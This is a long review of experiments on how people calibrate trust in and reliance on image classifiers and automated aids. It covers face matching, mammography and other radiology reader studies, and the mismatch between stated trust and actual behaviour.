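Akula and colleagues tested whether practice helps people predict the results of X-ToM, a program that finds body parts in sports photographs. They suspected that one session was too short for people to understand the program, so they had eight people do repeated sessions and tested their predictions after each one. They call the prediction score "reliance".

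Predictions about parts that the program finds directly from the pixels improved significantly after 2.5 sessions. Predictions about parts that it finds by combining smaller parts, or by working down from a larger one, took 4.5 sessions to improve significantly. This may be because participants saw more examples of direct detection. In the team's earlier games with online workers, 55 percent of the explanations illustrated it, against 23 and 22 percent for the other two methods. The follow-up had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from participants getting used to the test questions.

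Akula and colleagues ran a larger version for CX-ToM, with the VGG-16 network and eight non-experts for each kind of explanation. Each session had a study phase and a test, as in the main experiment. Scores rose fastest in the group that saw CX-ToM's explanations. No group improved significantly after the fifth session, and the groups that saw CAM or Grad-CAM saliency maps didn't improve significantly at all.

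With only eight people in each group, these missing improvements are weak evidence that people weren't learning. If each session tested people on eight pictures, as in the main experiment, a group gave only 64 answers per session. The change in a group's score between two sessions would then have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a gain would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. People may have learned something from saliency maps over several sessions, and the CX-ToM group may have kept learning slowly after the fifth.

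The sessions also ran back to back. If each was as long as the main experiment, people had studied 125 pictures and answered 40 test questions by the end of the fifth session. Akula and colleagues attribute the plateau to the difficulty of concentrating for so long, but people may instead have learned all they could from the explanations. Sessions spread over days or weeks, which the team hoped to try, would help to distinguish between these two causes and would also show whether people remember what they learned.

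These samples suggest that some people can get better at predicting an opaque model within one sitting if they see suitable explanations. The evidence comes mainly from VGG-16, because the X-ToM program works from a diagram of the human body and is less opaque. The samples can't establish how fast a typical user learns or when learning stops. Neither follow-up measured whether people became more willing to depend on the machine.

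### Where trust ratings settle

Other researchers have studied ratings and reliance over time, usually by scripting the machine's answers, which lets them set its accuracy exactly. But they have generally placed the errors at random, so people had no pattern to learn, and the experiments mostly test whether trust matches accuracy on average.

The most direct test of whether trust ratings settle in line with accuracy used a simulated production line, not an image classifier. In *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (Yu, Taib and colleagues, 2016), 22 people checked drinking glasses with the help of an automatic monitor, which turned on a warning light when it judged a glass to be faulty. The person passed or failed the glass, saw its real condition and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Nobody could see the glass before deciding, so they could not check the monitor's verdict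 first.

Each person worked through 30 glasses with each of four monitors, starting with a perfect monitor. The researchers left out one person who gave only extreme ratings, and rescaled everyone else's ratings to run from 0 to 1. In the table, a mean rank of 4 would mean everyone trusted that monitor most.

| Monitor's accuracy | Trust ratings over 30 glasses | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | reached the maximum after 13 glasses | 3.8 |
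| 90% | settled at a fairly high level from the 19th | 2.9 |
| 80% | steady, with a slight rise from the 15th | 2.0 |
| 70% | fell steadily from before the 10th, to 0.33 | 1.3 |

The final ratings were in the same order as the monitors' accuracy, although the differences in ratings between the 100 and 90 percent accurate monitors and between the 90 and 80 percent accurate monitors were not significant. People could therefore sense which monitors were better within about 20 glasses, at least when they saw the correct answer after every decision. The ratings don't show whether people trusted each monitor the right amount, because rescaling turned each rating into a position within that person's own range.

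Reliance varied little with accuracy. People followed all four monitors about 90 percent of the time or more, and only the 70 percent accurate monitor ended with significantly lower reliance than the perfect one. Yu and colleagues infer that the lowest accuracy people find acceptable is somewhere between 70 and 80 percent.

But it was sensible for people to rely heavily on the monitor even when it was 70 percent accurate, because they had no information of their own. They would be right about 70 percent of the time if they always followed it, compared with 58 percent if they matched its accuracy by following it on a random 70 percent of the glasses and going against it on the rest.

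The ratings also fit a pattern that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) draws from earlier research, in which a failure lowers trust by more than a success raises it. Suppose every success adds 1 point to a rating and every failure subtracts 3. Trust then rises if the machine is right more than 75 percent of the time and falls if it is right less often, which would produce the slight rise at 80 percent and the steady fall at 70. This rule explains how a machine that is usually right can keep losing trust, but it is too simple to be literally true, because it would eventually push every rating to the top or bottom of the scale.

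### Noticing that accuracy has changed

Each of Yu and colleagues' monitors kept the same accuracy throughout, but a real system can get better or worse, for example when its makers update it or when people start to photograph new kinds of things. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested whether people notice such changes. The researchers showed 153 people three rounds of 30 pictures in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. This task is detection rather than classification, and the researchers had made the boxes by hand.

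The program's accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent for some people, fell from 90 to 80 to 70 percent for others, and stayed at 80 percent for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in 90 pictures. When asked afterwards how the program had changed, people gave the most positive answers if it had improved and the least positive if it had declined. But their final trust ratings, based on statements such as "The system performs reliably", did not differ significantly with the direction of change.

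Every version was right on 80 percent of the pictures, so equal ratings are appropriate for the session as a whole. But a program that has climbed to 90 percent accuracy deserves more trust on the next picture than one that has dropped to 70 percent. People seem to have noticed the trend without adjusting their trust, although with only about 50 people for each direction, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

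About half of the participants also had to correct the program's errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The instructions said that the program would learn from these corrections, and a 45-second pause between rounds made this seem real. Whether or not the program improved, people who made corrections trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked each picture as right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable. The extra work may also have irritated people.

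*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) used images that are much harder to judge than whether a box surrounds a face. Some of the 131 participants sorted abstract shapes into two types by a rule they had to work out from examples. The others sorted images of faces and objects into real photographs and AI-generated fakes. Everyone did the task alone in one session and with a simulated image classifier in another. The classifier's labels were right about 90 percent of the time for the first 72 images, then 75, 60 and 45 percent of the time in successive blocks of 24, and 90 percent again for the last 72.

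People rated their trust five times during the session with labels. Their ratings did not clearly change after the block at 75 percent accuracy, but had changed by the end of the block at 45 percent. Peters and Scharlau conclude that trust falls only after a long run of errors or a high rate of them.

The direction of this change is uncertain. The paper's results, discussion and conclusion describe a fall in trust and a rise in distrust, but its abstract reports the opposite, and so do the signs in its statistical table if higher numbers mean more trust. A fall in trust is much more plausible when the labels are getting worse.

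A lag like this needn't mean that people were inattentive. Without feedback, they can judge a classifier mainly by how often it agrees with them. If there are two categories, the person is right on a share p of the images, the classifier is right on a share r, and their errors are unrelated, then:

share of images on which they agree = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

When Peters and Scharlau's participants worked alone, their average d' was 0.95, which corresponds to about 68 percent correct answers for a person who favours neither category.

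| Classifier's accuracy | Agrees with a person who is always right | Agrees with a person who is right 68% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 64% |
| 75% | 75% | 59% |
| 60% | 60% | 54% |
| 45% | 45% | 48% |

For the typical participant, the drop from 90 to 75 percent accuracy would have produced only about one extra disagreement in a block of 24 images, too few for anyone to notice reliably. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants were close to the middle column, where the whole change in accuracy is visible.

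In *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions*, Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2023) staged an AI's answers so that it usually agreed with a person's judgement of whether a face was real, to make it seem reliable, and occasionally disagreed. Individual participants' ratings of its reliability sometimes varied widely during the session, which a smooth group average can hide, though the experiment had only seven participants.

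### Telling people to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning would prepare people for the bad labels. They told everyone that the AI was very good at the task but made some errors. They then advised one group simply to use its labels. They told the other group that some errors might be obvious to a person, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

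| | Neutral instructions | Sceptical instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |

The warning made people very slightly more cautious about all the labels, but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The acceptance rates imply a d' of about 1.2 for that distinction in both groups. The labels improved people's sorting of the images by about the same amount in each group (a gain in d' of 0.89 with neutral instructions and 0.85 with sceptical ones). The experiment consisted of four smaller ones, which tested each kind of image both in a laboratory and online, and the warning helped in only one of them.

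Like telling people that an AI is overconfident, this kind of warning gives them a reason to doubt labels but no way to pick out the wrong ones. Peters and Scharlau compare their warning to the disclaimers on chatbots, and mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout did reduce over-reliance. A constant reminder may therefore work better than a one-time briefing.

### Machines that improve after a poor start

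Developers often release a system hoping it will improve with use. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether trust grows as a system improves. Participants judged whether a pattern of small squares, split 51 to 49, was mostly blue or mostly orange. A computer aid gave its recommendation first, and the pattern then appeared for 1.2 seconds. The aid was simulated automation rather than an image classifier, but it had a similar task, assigning a picture to one of two categories. Participants got no feedback on whether answers were right.

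In the first experiment, 98 people completed 300 trials in six blocks. The aid's reliability rose by 10 points per block, from 50 to 100 percent, for 53 of them and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other 45. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

Trust fell in both groups. In the group whose aid got worse, trust started high and dropped after a delay. In the group whose aid improved, trust declined steadily and did not recover even in the last block, when every recommendation was right.

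The lack of feedback probably explains part of this. The blog post *most people dont trust automation and it gets worse* (Dalhousie University) points out that people who weren't assessing the aid would not have known it was improving. Even people who did assess it would have seen little evidence of this. By the formula above, someone who is right on 65 percent of such patterns would agree with the aid 50 percent of the time when it was least accurate and only 65 percent when it was most accurate, a rise spread over 300 trials.

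The formula may also explain why Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust followed reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. If the confident people were also better at the task, they could use their own answers to judge the aid more accurately.

In the second experiment, another 49 people used an aid that started at 70 percent reliability, reached 100 percent in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that a very unreliable start can do lasting damage, and that developers should aim for about 70 percent reliability at release. But two starting points aren't enough to locate such a threshold. The people in the second experiment also joined separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two aids.

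Accumulated errors may have affected trust more than a bad first impression did. During the first block, people with the 70 percent aid trusted it less than people with the 50 percent aid trusted theirs. The groups diverged later. By the end of the third block, the aid that started at 50 percent had made about 60 wrong recommendations out of 150, and the one that started at 70 percent had made about 30.

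Behaviour again differed from ratings. As the aid that started at 50 percent accuracy improved, its users gave more right answers, even as their rated trust in it fell. They were probably still following its recommendations on at least some of the patterns they couldn't make out.

### Recovery after errors

Peters and Scharlau's participants behaved similarly once the bad labels had stopped. Their performance with the classifier's help fell from a d' of 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 during the bad period, then returned to 2.0. They also reported using the labels as much as at the start, but their trust ratings showed no comparable recovery over the last 72 images. Peters and Scharlau had expected the bad period to teach people to reject wrong labels and so perform better afterwards than before, but this didn't happen.

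Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, studied recovery from a single error. Their 364 participants saw a simulated classifier label 14 images. Some played a military operator looking for security risks, and others a social media moderator looking for content harmful to children. The classifier made either no mistakes or one, on the first image, the last image or one in between. Every mistake was a false alarm, and 117 other people had judged beforehand how serious each would be. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, from 1 to 5.

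Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came on the last image. When a mild error came last, trust was 3.35. Freel and colleagues conclude that severe errors reduce trust most when they come late, because people give recent events more weight and no correct classifications can follow to restore trust.

The researchers have better evidence that the severity of an error affects trust than that its timing does. Average trust was only slightly higher when the error came first (3.11) than when it came last (3.01). Comparing a severe error at the end with a severe error at the beginning would isolate the effect of timing, but they do not report a significant difference between these two conditions. The significant differences they report are all between a severe final error and either a mild error or no error. When they left out the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect of severity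 and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

Compared with no error, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting, which was significant, and by 0.55 points in the social media setting, which was not. This doesn't establish that the settings differ, because each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and two social media groups that saw no errors differed by about 0.27 points.

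Every classifier that made a mistake labelled 13 of 14 images correctly. If trust is an expectation of correct labels, the timing of the mistake should matter only as evidence that the classifier is getting worse, and one error is very weak evidence. It makes more sense for severity to affect reliance, because people with more to lose from a mistake can reasonably demand higher accuracy before they rely on a system.

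The participants' comments suggest that trust can recover from an early mistake. One moderator who saw an error on the first image wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". But some people in the military setting stayed wary after an early severe error, however many correct labels followed. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could make a system look more reliable than it is by ending a demonstration on a success. They asked for ratings immediately after the last image, so it is unclear how long such an impression would last.

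## Face matching and medical images

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special training and lost at most a small bonus for a wrong label. Border officers and radiologists also choose between a machine's answer and their own, but much more depends on their choices. Face-matching research tests a real security task, though mostly with members of the public. Clinical reader studies recruit specialists, who know that their mistakes on test cases won't harm patients.

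### One person or two

In a face matching task, a person decides whether two photographs show the same person (a match) or different people (a mismatch). A facial recognition system does this by using a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers. It classifies the pair as a match if the similarity between the lists is above a threshold, and as a mismatch otherwise. The best systems are right more than 99.9 percent of the time on good photographs. People typically get 70 to 90 percent of pairs right when they don't know the faces.

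Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 Americans judge 40 pairs of faces without help and another 40 with a system's answer on the screen. Participants knew that the system was 95 percent accurate but got no feedback on their own answers. The system was wrong about two of the 40 pairs. Some of these errors were real, and the researchers created the rest by reversing correct answers that had been close to the threshold.

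People were right 82.2 percent of the time when working alone and 91.3 percent with the system's help. They would have scored 95 percent by always copying the system's answer. The published averages imply that a typical person corrected 1.1 of the system's 2 wrong answers but overturned about 2.6 of its 38 right ones.

Carragher and colleagues also recorded how people judged the same pairs without help, so it is possible to calculate how often they would have agreed with the system anyway:

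| | Without seeing the system's answer | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 82% | 93% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 22% | 44% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Leaning (c; negative means towards the system) | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The advice moved people's answers towards the system's but made them no better at telling when the system was right or wrong. They discriminated just as well from their own view of the faces, so the d' of 1.6 is weaker evidence of good case-by-case calibration than it appears.

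A typical person would also find it hard to improve on this system. A person with a d' of 1.6 would do best to overrule it only when it seems very clearly wrong. This would correct about one in six of the system's errors, but raise accuracy only from 95 percent to about 95.4.

Before using the system, 130 people said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. On the pairs the system got wrong, both groups were right about 78 percent of the time when they judged alone. When they saw the system's wrong answer, this fell to 53 percent for those who trusted the system and about 67 percent for those who did not. The trusting group still gained more overall, because the system gave 19 right answers for every wrong one.

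Fifteen people got every pair right with the system's help. If everyone had been equally good at accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones, only about three would have done so by luck, so some people seem to be much better than average at supervising the system. These 15 had also done fairly well alone (86 percent, against 79 percent for people who scored below the system even with its help), so at least part of their advantage came from skill with faces.

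### Rare mismatches, scores and time pressure

Half of the pairs in that experiment were mismatches, but mismatches are rare in real passport checks. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used 160 pairs, of which only 16 were mismatches. The 110 participants, all from London, rated each pair before and after seeing the output of a real face recognition system, which they knew had been more than 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests. The system was right about all 160 pairs, but every participant overruled it at least once and so scored lower than it did.

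In one experiment, 54 people saw the system's similarity score, and in the next, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both kinds of output improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches by about the same amount. But people who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match", and so missed more mismatches. This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in the ratings they gave before seeing the system's answer. They had probably got used to a long run of matches.

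The scores also affected how people used individual answers. People who saw them changed their ratings a lot when a score was far from the threshold and little when it was close. People who saw only the verdict changed their ratings by about the same amount whether the system was certain or not. Seeing the scores therefore led to a form of case-by-case calibration, since people gave more weight to the answers that were more likely to be right. But the system made no errors, so the experiment can't show whether the scores would have helped people catch an error.

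Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested this with FaceNet, an openly available network that was about 93 percent accurate on their pairs. In one experiment, 75 people saw FaceNet's answer for every pair and its similarity score for half of them. The scores raised people's accuracy by only about 1 percent. All of that gain came on pairs that FaceNet got right, so the scores did not help people catch its errors. People's accuracy was about 29 percent lower when FaceNet was wrong, though this may be partly because FaceNet tends to fail on difficult pairs.

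In another of their experiments, 94 people, mostly German students, judged face pairs alone or with FaceNet's verdicts. The screen showed FaceNet's accuracy as 95 percent, 70 percent or unknown, although its real accuracy was the same each time. People's performance did not differ significantly between the stated accuracies. As a group they did not beat FaceNet, but with its help between 30 and 40 individuals did in each condition. This is weak evidence that people used FaceNet's verdicts well, since 30 people also beat it when working alone.

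Kokje and colleagues also set the share of mismatches at 50, 10 or 5 percent without telling participants. People were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare, as in London, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. The rarest condition had only two mismatches in 40 pairs, so the result depends heavily on how difficult those two were.

Officers in a busy passport hall also have to decide quickly. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, people answered, saw the answer from a system that was 92.3 percent accurate, and answered again. Seeing the system's answers improved people's accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds, but their average accuracy stayed below the system's. When the system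 was wrong, people's accuracy fell at all three viewing times.

This design separates trusting the system from checking its answer better than most designs do. People could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, so those who changed their own answers had to rely on the system or on their memory.

### Radiologists and mammograms

Radiologists know much more about mammograms than members of the public know about strangers' faces. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this knowledge protects radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

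| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Lowest possible d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column shows how well each group told right suggestions from wrong ones, calculated by assuming that every incorrect rating after a wrong suggestion copied that suggestion. The true values are probably higher, because a radiologist can also choose a rating that is neither correct nor suggested. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with trainee radiologists, avoids this ambiguity by counting only answers that match the wrong suggestion.

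Experience made little difference to the accuracy of ratings when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. The inexperienced group may have trusted wrong suggestions almost as much as right ones. The very experienced group trusted wrong suggestions somewhat less than right ones, but more than half of their ratings after a wrong suggestion were still incorrect.

The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the study had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The drop of up to 60 percentage points therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

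### The same readers with and without a real system

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared readers' judgements with and without AI, using a commercial system instead of invented suggestions. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. The system marked suspicious regions and scored each from 10 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many of its errors, so it was right about only 32 of the 60 cases. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked at least one region in 14 healthy ones.

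For the cancers that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, despite their long experience. With AI, they also looked at these images slightly less intently, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

Seeing the system's false alarms made the readers less likely to raise false alarms themselves. Of the healthy cases that the system marked, they correctly cleared a median of 21 percent without AI and 39 percent with the system's marks on the screen. This may be because a low score from the system reassured them about something that had worried them before. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which the system's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did so with it.

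Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to call any case suspicious in the second round. That would lower detection of the missed cancers and raise the share of healthy cases they cleared. Every reader used the AI second, so the order may have affected the results. Either way, these two results don't show that readers learned which of the system's answers to trust.

AI can also help radiologists tell cancers from healthy images. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. In *Mammography Study*, Hall (2025) reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. A measure of how well they ranked cancers above healthy cases rose by 4 percent with AI, but their sensitivity, specificity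 and reading time did not differ. Concentrating on suspicious areas saves effort if the system marks the right ones, but could make an unmarked cancer easier to miss.

A radiologist who changes a rating after seeing AI output may have checked the image again or deferred to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they made changes. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A radiologist could therefore become more confident in a mistaken rating without looking at the image again.

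### Brain scans and chest X-rays

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives the clearest contrast between novices and experts. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had raised a false alarm:

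| Readers' experience | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The most experienced readers were better at holding to their judgement when the AI disagreed, not simply better at recognising a normal scan, since all three groups did equally well alone. In one example, the AI had marked a widening at the root of a small artery, which an expert could recognise as a harmless, normal variation. But the 30 ratings per group probably came from three readers looking at ten scans each, so one stubborn or suggestible reader could change the pattern considerably.

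*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. General warnings had little effect on Peters and Scharlau's participants either. The review also cites a study of tissue samples in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led people to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases.

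Explanations may help radiologists dismiss false alarms, but not find more disease. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Their balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and diseased images equal weight, was 79.1 percent with an opaque AI and 83.8 percent with one that explained its output. Both groups found 90.4 percent of the diseased images, so the whole gain came from healthy ones. These figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77 percent of healthy images with explanations and 68 percent without.

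### At the border and in the clinic

Test sets contain far more errors than people encounter at work. Two thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' study were cancers, but fewer than one in a hundred women who attend routine screening have cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that an unusually high share of cancers may subconsciously change how suspicious an image has to look before a radiologist acts. The percentages from these studies are therefore a poor guide to how often AI will mislead a radiologist in routine work.

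Rare errors could make over-reliance worse. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first received only correct advice about faces, plus feedback on their own answers. They relied on the advice more over time, and made more mistakes when wrong advice came later. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, these suggestions were meant to establish the system's credibility. A good commercial system could give hundreds of correct answers before its first serious error.

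Feedback at work is also slow and one-sided. If a radiologist sends a healthy woman for further tests, the false alarm is usually discovered within weeks. If the radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, it may not be discovered for years. Taib and colleagues used up to three years of follow-up to establish which of their cases were healthy. Radiologists can therefore learn when to distrust the AI's alarms much more easily than when to distrust its all-clears. This could be one reason experienced readers resisted false alarms on brain scans but not missed cancers on mammograms, though the studies differed in many other ways.

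Years on the job don't reliably improve face matching, perhaps partly because an officer who lets an impostor through may never find out. Carragher and Hancock (2022) cite a study in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, although individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57 to 95 percent. Specialist facial examiners, who have extensive training, do much better. Without feedback, trust can also rise for no good reason. Carragher and colleagues' participants rated their trust in the system slightly higher after using it (7.8 out of 10, up from 7.5), although nobody had told them which of its answers were right.

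Professionals also have to answer for their decisions. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that feeling accountable can make people less likely to follow automated advice. But it could also make them reject good advice. Almog's participants switched to a classifier's labels less often when they expected someone to review their choices, and their accuracy fell. A radiologist may follow every alarm for fear of being blamed for a missed cancer, or ignore too many for fear of being blamed for copying a machine.

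An expert can also have good reasons to ignore a system that is more accurate overall. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues found that even students mostly ignored a 70 percent accurate algorithm on easy mammograms and used it more on hard ones. A radiologist may also have a patient's earlier scans and medical history, which many image classifiers don't receive. Reader studies that provide only the current image remove this advantage, so they may underestimate how well experts can choose when to overrule a system.

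Poor image quality is another reason for doubt, and people can see it without special training. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested without corroborating evidence after an identification from a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. A system's excellent record on passport photographs was no reason to trust its answer about that picture.

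## Whether stated trust agrees with behaviour

People's ratings of a classifier often don't match how they use it. In Rittenberg and colleagues' study, participants followed an improving aid while rating it lower and lower. In Ingram and colleagues' study, participants accepted 87 percent of the right labels on clear pictures but rated their trust at 72 out of 100. Papenmeier and colleagues found that the trust people reported in a tweet classifier didn't match the trust they showed by changing their answers. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, notes such discrepancies in several studies.

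Some of these gaps may arise only because stated trust and behaviour are measured on different scales. But people may also be rating something other than accuracy, or using a classifier for reasons that have little to do with trust.

### What people weigh besides accuracy

Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, asked people how they judged a classifier. They trained three versions of a small neural network, with accuracies of 51, 65 and 83 percent, to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, such as cats and ships. Each participant saw ten pictures labelled by each version in each of three displays, which showed the top answer, the top three answers, or the top three with bars for their probabilities. The researchers then interviewed 15 participants, ten students who had taken a course in machine learning or data science and five engineers who worked in the field.

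All 15 participants preferred the display with probabilities. Many had counted errors but also considered how plausible and severe each one was. Calling a cat a dog seemed more forgivable than calling it an aeroplane. One engineer said the first error he noticed "destroyed my trust".

Severe errors are a good reason to rely on a system less, but the plausibility of its errors is a poor guide to its accuracy. If two classifiers are both wrong on a fifth of pictures, people will probably think better of one that confuses cats with dogs than of one that makes less plausible mistakes, although the less plausible mistakes are easier to catch. Heuer and Breiter suggest that developers could shape a system's errors, since plausible errors might raise trust and implausible ones might warn users. The warning could be useful, but raising trust without raising accuracy would often make average calibration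 worse.

One student still doubted the systems' overall accuracy because he had seen only a small sample of their results. His doubt was reasonable. If each system labelled ten random pictures, then about a quarter of the time the 65 percent accurate one would make no more errors than the 83 percent accurate one.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether trusting a system means the same as relying on its predictions. Seven considered the two the same, mostly the same or similar. Others distinguished between them, and one said he would rely on a system without trusting it. Another described reliance as not checking again whether something is correct. The interviews were in German, so English speakers might distinguish the words a little differently, but a question like "How much do you trust this system?" probably means different things to different people in any language.

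### Trusting an app and checking its answers

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 people who had chosen for themselves to use Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. All but one used it at least once a week. The researchers picked people with varied knowledge of birds and of AI.

Most participants said Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten, and they called it trustworthy. One of its developers had put its accuracy on good photographs at around 90 percent in 2016, so participants may have been well calibrated on average. They based their trust not only on the app's record but also on the reputations of the birdwatching community and the app's maker, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology.

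These users still didn't accept every answer. They were more sceptical when the app named a species that was rare in the area, or when the bird was a small brown one that even experts struggle to identify. Some compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures, feature by feature. Others tried to see a bird that the app had identified by sound, or asked more experienced birdwatchers. A few disregarded any answer they couldn't confirm.

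A user can trust an app in general and still doubt a particular answer. Suppose two similar species live in an area, and 98 of every 100 birds belong to the common one. If an app tells them apart correctly 90 percent of the time, then for every 100 birds it will name the rare species correctly about 1.8 times and wrongly about 9.8 times. A user who knows that the app is 90 percent accurate should therefore reject most of its identifications of the rare species. Merlin users, however, can enter their location and the date. If the app has already allowed for the bird's rarity, a user who doubts the answer because the bird is rare counts the rarity twice.

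Users also need knowledge to check the app's answers. One novice said of the app, "As far as I know, it's been perfect", but added that they didn't know enough to notice its mistakes. Participants who judged answers by how hard the bird was to identify assumed that birds that are hard for people are also hard for the app. That assumption is often wrong for image classifiers, but Kim and colleagues couldn't test it for Merlin because they had no access to its models.

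None of the participants described deciding against using Merlin in ordinary use, but some did decide against it in higher-stakes scenarios posed by the researchers. In one scenario, a vet needed to know the species of a sick bird before treating it. Some participants would have recommended Merlin, with further checks. Others thought the app would also fail to identify a bird that neither they nor the vet could name, or that its training pictures included few sick birds. In another scenario, participants could win or lose money identifying birds on a game show, but could use only one resource. Several would have picked Merlin if they had to answer quickly or identify a sound, and a field guide or other people if they had more time.

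This study's main weakness for comparing stated trust with behaviour is that it relies entirely on what users said. The researchers did not record how often users accepted an answer without checking it, and people may remember their careful moments better than their careless ones. They also spoke only to active users, not to people who had tried the app and given it up.

### Distrust as a separate dimension

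A birdwatcher who likes an app but double-checks its identifications of rare species seems to trust and distrust it at once. Most questionnaires can't capture this, because they score distrust as the low end of trust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether trust and distrust are opposites. They used the most common trust questionnaire in the field, which has seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Its creators had found an almost perfect negative correlation between the two sets (about −0.95) and combined them into one score.

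The 1,485 participants each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed, for example by saying that the sky is brown. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, but part of that reflects the difference between good and bad systems. Among people who watched the same video, the correlation was only about −0.5, as estimated from the published averages and spreads. A statistical model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted the answers better than a model with one score, though it missed one of the usual standards for a good fit.

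Trust and distrust may look like separate attitudes partly because of wording. People sometimes misread negative statements or skim past them, which can make one attitude look like two, as Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot with poems but distrusts its scientific references. This doesn't show that trust and distrust are separate, because asking about trust in each task would capture the same difference. A distrust score is more clearly useful when a person's overall trust is middling, because it can help distinguish someone who has no opinion of a system yet from someone with strong reasons both to trust and to distrust it.

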